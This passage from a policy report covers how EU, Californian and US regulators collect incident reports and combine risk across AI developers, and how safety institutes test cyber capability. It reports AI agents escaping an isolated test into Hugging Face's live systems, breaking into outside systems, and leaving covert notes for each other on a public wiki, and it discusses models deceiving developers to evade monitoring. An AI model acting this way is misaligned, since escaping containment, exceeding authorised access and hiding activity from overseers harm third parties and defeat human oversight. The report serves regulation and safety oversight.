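Independent experts can also prompt the Office to act. The Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 experts in June 2026. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a *qualified alert* if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the systemic risk criteria but isn't being treated accordingly. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but doesn't have to. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about models escaping control, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission's page on the panel, updated in November, describes the meeting but doesn't mention any alert.

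Employees and contractors can also report to the Office anonymously through a whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Office about its provider. These channels may reveal incidents that a developer chose not to report.

### The first requests and the investigation

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 29 August according to Mondaq and on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. The other went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use.

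It isn't entirely clear whether the requests were binding. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", and for AI systems, as opposed to models, a "simple" request creates no obligation to answer. But Mondaq describes requests to model providers as legally binding, and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the same of those sent to several Chinese companies. According to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), she also confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their models attacked other companies.

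Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission is investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relays the Euronews report without having verified it, the Office had judged the documents the companies provided voluntarily to be insufficient. By early December the case does not seem to have led to a fine or a restriction on any model.

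The investigation may depend on whether the Act covers testing at all. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the summer's incidents. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, also say that the current rules don't apply to research, testing or development. The Commission disagrees and says it can act from the testing phase onward if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The outcome matters a great deal for an aggregate account of risk, because the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta described earlier took place during training or testing. Companies that signed the Code are less able to rely on the exemption, since they promised to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle".

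OpenAI's reports so far show that whether a company reports an event depends heavily on the definition of a serious incident. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach but, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, made no formal report about its agents' use of RubyGems, a software registry, in May. Independent researchers claim that the agents looked for a security flaw to exploit there. OpenAI says the agents did harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

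A third case involved DseWiki, a German website for software developers. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left results and hints for one another on the site. The researchers who found them counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. Asked about the case in early September, a Commission spokesman said OpenAI had filed an incident report, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case, so the spokesman may have meant the Hugging Face report.

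Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty fairly narrowly. That interpretation could be legally correct, because the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The wiki edits did little damage on their own, but the three cases together suggest that OpenAI's agents repeatedly used outside systems without authorisation. The Office would have missed most of that pattern if it had relied on formal reports.

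### Combining reports from three developers

Suppose the Office wants to estimate the chance that, in the next year, a model from any of three developers will help someone carry out a chemical attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Developers A and B have signed the Code, and C has not.

The Office starts with the risk tiers. Company A has five tiers, and its model is in the third, which covers models that help trained chemists. Company B has three, and its model is in the second, which covers models that help people with no training. A's model has the higher number, but B's is probably more dangerous because it could help many more people. The Office can ignore the tier numbers and use the companies' descriptions to place both models on its own scale.

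The test results are harder to compare. A reports that its model correctly answered 62% of questions about laboratory faults. B reports that untrained volunteers completed 30% of a practice procedure with its model and 20% without it. The Office cannot tell from these figures how A's model would have done in B's experiment. It would have to give both models the same test or persuade the companies to do so.

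A estimates a 0.1% to 0.3% chance of such an attack with its model's help, while B describes the chance for its model only as "unlikely", which the Code allows. If the Office takes "unlikely" to mean anything from 0.1% to 5%, the combined risk from the two models is between 0.1% and 5.3%, however the two risks are related. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from B's use of "unlikely", so asking B for a numerical range would help much more than further tests of A's model.

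C hasn't sent a Model Report, because it never promised one. Meta is a real example of a non-signatory. The Office can request information, but C may have assessed its model by a completely different method. This gap could matter more than the other problems. If C's model is the least protected, informed attackers would choose it, and the Office could have excellent reports from A and B and still miss most of the risk.

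Models released before August 2025 leave another gap, because companies have until August 2027 to bring them into line with the Act. The Code also exempts a model from its security commitments if a more capable one is freely available to download. Each new model released for free download can therefore reduce what other companies must do to prevent theft, and perhaps what they report about it.

Finally, the three companies may each see part of a danger that none of them has to report. Suppose each blocks 40 requests in one month for the same missing step in making a nerve agent, all with the same unusual wording. Nobody is hurt, so there is no serious incident to report, and the Office never learns of the 120 requests, which together look like an organised effort. If A's model had answered one of those requests and someone had died, A's incident report should have mentioned the other attempts.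 The Office could then have asked B and C whether they had seen the same wording.

With the reports it has, the Office could still rank the models by whom they might help, give a range for the combined risk of the models it has information on, and list the models left out. But it should not present this range as a total for the industry.

### No duty to calculate a total

Neither the Act nor the Code requires the Office to assess the combined risk from all models or publish a figure for it. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would at least show how many models a combined estimate should cover. Under the Code, companies publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary, so outsiders can't easily estimate the combined risk themselves.

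The AI Act requires each company to assess systemic risks "at Union level" and lets the Office test models to investigate them. The Scientific Panel must also warn the Office about systemic risks. But the Act mostly directs these powers at individual models and their providers. For example, a qualified alert concerns a model that poses a concrete risk, so it doesn't fit a danger that arises only when attackers combine three models. The panel could perhaps send an alert about each of the three, but it would have to argue that each one poses a risk.

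The Office could do much of this work with its existing powers. In its August requests on safety, it asked the leading developers about the same three topics. In the next round, it could ask every provider to estimate, as a range, the probability of the same harm over the same twelve months, and to report how many serious attempts the provider had blocked. The main legal obstacle is that a request must state its purpose and seek information needed to check the compliance of the company receiving it. A company might object that an industry total has nothing to do with its own compliance. The Office could reply that it can't judge whether a company has properly assessed risks at EU level without knowing what other models add to them. Nobody appears to have tested either argument in court.

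The Office would also need to decide what it could publish without breaching its confidentiality duties. It would have to choose who would do the work, since only about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

Public proposals have mostly been narrower. In March, the Code's signatories discussed an industry-wide forecast of capabilities, but not a combined estimate of risk. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that in July, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers early and impose penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, wanted regulators to concentrate on the few companies developing the most capable models. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has proposed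 talks with the leading developers to "pace" the technology. A combined estimate would help in those talks, because a government that asks several companies to slow down needs to know whether the total risk is falling or has only moved from one company to another.

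## How California and other US governments collect and summarise reports

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to combine some of the reports it receives from AI developers into an annual summary (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has the full text). The first summary is due on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Office may also combine the reports it receives, but no law requires it to.

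### What developers send to Cal OES

SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so the EU rules can cover a model that SB 53 does not. A developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, is above $500 million is a *large frontier developer* and has extra duties.

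Every frontier developer must report a *critical safety incident* to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can file reports too. Cal OES must review the developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That authority need not be Cal OES. The developer probably still has to send Cal OES the ordinary report within 15 days, but the wording leaves some doubt. If developers decided they didn't have to send it, the yearly summary could miss the most urgent incidents.

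Large developers also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from *internal use*, meaning a company's use of its own models, such as letting an unreleased model write code on its servers. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives Cal OES in writing. Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal that accepts both the incident reports and the summaries.

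The internal-use summaries cover risks that the public can't otherwise see. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment, but it can keep its assessments of internal use confidential. If five large developers followed the default schedule, Cal OES would receive about 20 summaries a year.

Large developers that break these rules face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to recover. Smaller frontier developers that hide an incident also break the law, but SB 53 sets no penalty for them.

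### Testing the definition on the Hugging Face incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The table compares each with the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test and reached Hugging Face's live systems.

| Kind of incident | Does it require death or injury? | Does the Hugging Face incident fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Yes | No, because there are no reports of injuries |
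| Harm from a catastrophic risk that becomes real | It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | No, because the reported damage is far below that scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes | No, although OpenAI arguably lost control |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No | Possibly |

Only deception could fit the definition, and it has further conditions, including that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. Exploiting a software flaw to reach the internet doesn't in itself deceive the developer, so an agent that also hid its activity from OpenAI's monitors would come closer to the definition.

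The behaviour must also have shown a materially increased catastrophic risk. The breakout is reasonable evidence of that, because the scenarios in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk include unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control.

SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI said the incident happened during an internal test that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). OpenAI could argue that the test was designed to elicit what happened, but the exclusion is probably narrower, because a test of hacking skill isn't designed to make a model deceive its developer.

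OpenAI could therefore reasonably have concluded that it didn't have to report the incident to California. Outsiders can't easily find out what it decided, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

The same problem affects many of the roughly 30 cases that developers disclosed between July and October. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in four incidents, but there are no reports that anyone was physically hurt. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights doesn't count unless it leads to death or injury, although companies that follow the EU's code must report such a theft within five days. SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition, which covers a weight theft that causes loss of property. That definition helps decide which employees are protected, but it doesn't change what companies must report.

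California's first summary may therefore contain few incidents, or none, for a year in which developers disclosed dozens.

### The annual report

Each year, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents. This covers only incidents the agency has reviewed since the previous report, which excludes unreviewed tips from the public. The report must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

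The requirement doesn't cover internal-use summaries. SB 53 also lets Cal OES and the attorney general pass incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, federal agencies and other state agencies, but that provision doesn't cover the summaries either. Cal OES must restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid a general sentence about them in the annual report, but Cal OES would have little reason to risk including one.

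This gap matters for events like the Hugging Face breach. A large developer's framework must address the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use, so OpenAI's next internal-use summary would be a natural place to discuss the breach, even if it filed no incident report. Cal OES could then learn a good deal about the breach from the summary but leave it out of the annual report.

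SB 53 requires two other yearly reports. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must summarise reports from whistleblowers in the same anonymous form. If an employee and her company reported the same incident separately, it could appear in both summaries, and readers couldn't tell that it was one event. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but it isn't required to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

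As of August 2026, Cal OES didn't appear to have issued its first annual report, which isn't due until 1 January. The state's online register of required reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed that due date but no filed report.

The number of incidents in California's report could fall in later years even if developers report as many as before. Cal OES may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's, and developers may then follow it instead. The federal rules don't have to require developers to send California a copy of each report, so some incidents might be reported only to the federal government.

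### New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

New York's RAISE Act requires safety disclosures and incident reports, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with its safeguards.

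A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would move reporting to the federal government. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its five original cosponsors include Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

| Law or bill | Who reports, and to whom | What they report, and what the government summarises | Start |
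|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to Cal OES | Critical safety incidents and, from large developers, internal-use risk; Cal OES summarises only reviewed incidents | Reporting since 2026; first summary due 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with oversight by a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Safety disclosures and incidents | 1 January 2027 |
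| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, with checks by independent auditors | Compliance with the law's safeguards | Annual audits from 2028 |
| Federal, FRONTIER Act (not yet law) | Frontier developers, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Critical safety incidents and, from large developers, internal-use risk; the Under Secretary summarises only reviewed incidents | Reporting channel within 180 days of enactment; first summary by 1 January 2028 |

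The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows heavily from SB 53, but it would count loss of control and theft of model weights as incidents even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face breach would then probably qualify as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define that phrase. It is less clear whether Anthropic's break-ins would qualify, because the company had told its models to hack and the mistake was that the network was connected to the internet.

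A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. The Under Secretary could also require more information by regulation, which could include details a shared register needs, such as the supplier involved and the safeguard that failed.

Another federal proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill. But the bill would not cover that breach. According to Broadband Breakfast, it applies only to incidents outside structured testing and only to systems that companies offer to others, and the breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

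The FRONTIER Act would also create a source of information that SB 53 lacks. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private assessor with a federal licence. The assessor would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate. To pass, a model's expected benefits would have to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. An assessor would need at least rough estimates of those probabilities to apply the test properly.

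However, six developers could all pass their assessments even if the total risk exceeded the total benefit. Six similar models may offer little more benefit than one, while their risks could add up. The bill doesn't require anyone to combine the assessments, and the yearly summary for Congress would cover only incidents.

### Emergency orders

Cal OES collects reports but can't stop a release. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an *imminent catastrophic risk*.

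The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. It would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. A company that broke an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

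The Secretary would have to base each order on a finding about a particular model. If attackers needed models from two companies to build a weapon, the Secretary would have to show that each model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. That might be possible, because the definition requires only that a model "materially contribute" to the harm. It would be harder to justify an order on the grounds that several developers' separate, moderate risks added up to an unacceptable total.

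The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Preemption and the November revision

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would preempt (override) some state laws. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate people and companies that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases.

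Despite the word "new", the clause appears to cover laws already in force. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. If Congress passed this version, California's yearly summaries would probably end soon after they began.

Section 9 has no delayed start, but the federal government would have 180 days to open its reporting channel. Until the channel opened, a developer might not have to report an incident to either government unless it threatened someone's life. State attorneys general could later opt in to receive the federal reports.

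On 19 November 2026, Trahan outlined a revision that would make the federal law a minimum, or "floor". It would override only weaker state laws, so states could keep more protective ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Federal officials could also order developers to correct inadequate safeguards.

The revision would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In August, after the Hugging Face breach, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam had asked for new language on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

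It may be hard to decide whether a state law is more protective than a federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. SB 53 is weaker on incidents than the federal FRONTIER Act, because it allows 15 days to report them and usually requires an injury. But a company with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would have to send summaries about internal use to California and not to Washington, because the federal bill requires them only from companies that have spent at least $1 billion. A court or an agency would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or one requirement at a time.

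The length of preemption has also caused confusion. At a panel on 1 December, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia criticised a three-year ban on state rules (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The three-year limit comes from the Great American AI Act, the June draft that the bill grew out of, but Section 9 of the bill has no end date.

As of early December 2026, the FRONTIER Act has not become law, and Trahan has released only an outline of the revision. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). He has not signed on to Trahan's changes, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without him.

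If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models, but it considers the scope and timing uncertain because a Republican will still be president.

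### What a yearly count can show about combined risk

Suppose California's first report covers six incidents. In four, a model deceived its developer, and in two, a loss of control injured someone. Legislators would learn what kinds of failure occur. Five of the six involved internal use at the companies, which would give legislators a good reason to look beyond public releases. If the agency kept the same categories, later reports could show whether each kind of failure was becoming more common.

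The Cal OES report would not give the chance of a catastrophe. Developers don't have to estimate how close an incident came to a larger disaster, and Cal OES doesn't have to publish how many models or test runs the incidents came from. The deception cases would be the most useful evidence, because they are the only ones that qualify as incidents under SB 53 before anyone is harmed.

A report that lists no catastrophes would also be weak evidence of safety. If catastrophes happened at random, at an average rate of three a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of a year without one. One year without a catastrophe therefore rules out only rates above about three a year, at 95% confidence. Ten such years would lower that limit to 0.3 a year, which still means a 26% chance of at least one catastrophe each year. The lower limit also assumes that the risk stays the same for ten years, which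 is unlikely for AI.

Adding the states' counts together could count some incidents twice, because developers may have to report the same incident to both California and New York. Fiefia also plans to bring back a Utah bill with its own reporting duty. If California counted six incidents and New York counted five, the true number could be from six to 11. Readers couldn't match the incidents if both states published only anonymous totals, but a federal agency with the original reports could. SB 53 lets California send those reports to the federal government.

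The internal-use summaries could provide something closer to a probability. Like the AI Office, Cal OES could ask every large developer to give a range for the chance that its internal use of models will cause an event above SB 53's catastrophic-risk threshold within twelve months. It could then calculate a range for the combined risk from internal use. SB 53 doesn't stop Cal OES from asking, but it doesn't prescribe a format for the summaries, so developers could decline to give a number.

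## Government testing of combined capability and monitoring by safety institutes

Companies' reports to EU and California authorities start from their own tests, which are hard to compare. Governments can also test the models directly. If a safety institute gives every developer's model the same tasks, it can see which model is the most capable and how quickly capabilities are improving across the field. The British institute already does this for hacking. But "combined capability" can mean several things, and a government has to decide which to track.

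### Four quantities that move separately

A government could track the highest capability of any model in the world, the number of models above some danger level, how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed models, or how many people use the dangerous models.

In the invented example below, a model passes the danger level when it can complete a hacking task that takes a human expert one hour. The open-weight delay is how long ago a closed model first matched today's best open-weight model.

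| Date | Longest task the best model can do | Models above the danger level | Open-weight delay | People using models above the danger level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 hours | 2 | 9 months | 30 million |
| April | 6 hours | 3 | 12 months | 30 million |
| July | 6 hours | 6 | 6 months | 35 million |
| October | 6 hours | 6 | 9 months | 90 million |

Between January and April, one company releases a much better model to a few vetted customers. The best capability triples to six hours, but the number of users barely changes. By July, two rivals and an open-weight developer have passed the danger level, so the number of models above it doubles to six, while the best capability stays at six hours. Nobody releases anything important between July and October, but a popular phone app adopts one of the six models, and the number of users more than doubles.

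The right quantity to measure depends on the danger. The best capability among all models limits what a well-informed attacker with access to every model could do. The number of models matters more if they might escape their developers' control, because each additional model is another chance of an escape. The delay before attackers can run the same capability without safeguards is the time defenders have to fix their systems. Accidents, such as harm from bad medical advice, increase with use.

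The delay alone can be misleading. In the table it is nine months in both January and October, but only in October can anyone download a model above the danger level. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) similarly argues that the United States should judge Chinese AI systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are.

### From test results to one trend

To measure the best capability over time, an institute gives each new model the same tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. Suppose a model succeeds on 85% of 15-minute tasks, 75% of 30-minute tasks and 65% of one-hour tasks. Its success rate falls to 80% at a task length of about 21 minutes, which is its *time horizon* at 80% reliability.

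The institute then fits a curve to the record-holding models:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here h₀ is the time horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time in months. If the record rises from 21 minutes to 84 minutes in a year, it has doubled twice, so d is six months.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published the clearest government series of this kind in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. UK AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

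In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. In a year, a 16-minute time horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster rate.

Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. In May, UK AISI said it was unclear whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

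The acceleration before those two models seems fairly well supported. When the institute removed any single model from the data, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate tests of software engineering. But neither figure is a forecast, and both describe tasks that cover only part of a real attack.

UK AISI also runs longer tests on *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete the institute's second range. An institute that tested each model only once, before release, would have missed the newer version's improvement.

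UK AISI covers several areas, including cyber, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. UK AISI found that in chemistry and biology, models first reached its expert baseline for open-ended questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. That score has no doubling time in hours, as the cyber trend does, so an institute can't average the two into one figure for overall capability.

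A curve through the record holders also doesn't measure total risk. If a fifth company matches the record, the curve doesn't change, though the company may add to the risk. Nor do tests of single models show what attackers could do by combining them, which was Kasirzadeh's objection to judging models one at a time. An institute could test this by running the same range with a program that can pass each step to any of four companies' models. If the best single model completed 15 steps on average and the combination completed 22, the extra seven would measure the danger that no company's own assessment includes. The test should leave the companies' safeguards on, since getting around refusals is one of the main reasons to combine models.

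### How far behind the open-weight models are

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The institute gave the models 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty, from tasks a data analyst could do to tasks that need an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the cyber range it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

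The longer figure rests on weaker evidence, because the institute has far fewer ranges than short tasks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a five-month-old closed model on the short tasks but did worse on the range than a closed model seven months older, which wasn't the best of its time. The institute also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Its result covers only cyber, so the delay for biology could be longer or shorter.

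UK AISI warns that its finding of a four-to-seven-month lag does not predict when an open-weight model will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Adding the lag to that date would give a range of August to November. UK AISI and its American counterpart later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, and Kimi K3 could not complete the hardest levels. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

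The same delay also leaves a larger gap when progress is fast. If the time horizon doubles every eight months, a six-month delay leaves open-weight models able to do tasks a little over half as long as the frontier's. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, they can do tasks about two-fifths as long. But a shorter time horizon doesn't always protect the target, because some open-weight models are very cheap. UK AISI put the cost of one long run on a range at about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 run. If each run had a 3% chance of success, independent of the others, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. A well-defended company might notice the first few failures, though, whereas UK AISI's ranges had no defenders.

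### What the American center tests

The US counterpart of UK AISI is part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 the government had renamed it again to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISI tests whether models can help with cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It can test in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

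Developers often give the center versions of their models with weakened or no safeguards. Testing these versions is the right way to measure what a model can do, but it overstates what an ordinary attacker could get from the released product. An estimate of misuse risk also needs results from tests of the released product.

President Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, directed agencies to build a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as *covered frontier models*. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners,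 which the developer and the government choose together. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) suggested that agencies might build on the center's existing tests. A single benchmark for all developers would also give the government a count of models above a danger level, the second of the four quantities. That count would cover only cyber capability, so it would leave out a model that could help make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

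The order rules out compulsory licensing, but companies may not feel free to refuse. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, confirmed on 26 June that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said it didn't want this to become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only".

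Outsiders can't settle that dispute because the administration finalised the detailed framework in August without publishing it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. A ban on sharing would make joint testing with Britain much harder. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (Tech Policy Press) suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the review applies to them.

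The center's results have also become less visible. In June the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), by November the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The government may therefore have a trend line like Britain's that Congress and the public can't see.

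### Chinese developers and joint tests

American agreements don't cover Chinese companies. A source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that Trump's framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about. The article also says that nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release.

China has a safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, but in June 2025 it didn't appear set up to test frontier models independently. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as more of a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government.

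The closest thing to a monitoring service across both countries is a non-government platform described in Concordia AI's *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. It tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Its first report covered the third quarter of 2025. By the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. A combined score could have risen with the gains on misuse and hidden the stagnation on loss of control.

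Governments also test together. Nine countries and the European Union formed a network of institutes in November 2024. In its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model to learn how to make their results comparable. Later exercises tested AI agents. UK AISI announced that Britain and Australia had agreed in May 2026 to collaborate on testing methods and share research findings. In the Kimi K3 test, two governments went further by jointly evaluating a Chinese company's model and publishing a result.

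The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, gives governments a shared summary of the evidence but includes no tests of its own. An update ahead of the 2026 edition estimated that open-weight models trail the leading models by less than a year (Bengio, 2025). This estimate covers AI capability in general, so it is consistent with Britain's shorter figures for cyber capability. Neither the update nor the national tests add up the risk from all developers.

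### Watching models after release

Testing before release can't reveal how people will use a model or what it will do once it has access to real accounts and websites. After release, an institute would want to track incidents, misuse, copied models and agents acting online.

Incident databases and reporting laws capture some AI incidents. Companies' logs hold the best evidence of misuse, but an institute can learn something without them. It could send the same 200 harmful requests to every public model on the first of each month. If one company's model answers 4 of them in June and 31 in July, its filter has probably weakened, even if the company has announced nothing. If two companies' models start answering more of the requests in the same month, the institute could ask whether the companies share a supplier.

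Open-weight models are harder to track. A hosting site can count downloads, but users can strip out the safeguards, pass copies on and run them privately, where nobody can monitor them. The developer can't withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous, so most of the useful monitoring has to happen before release.

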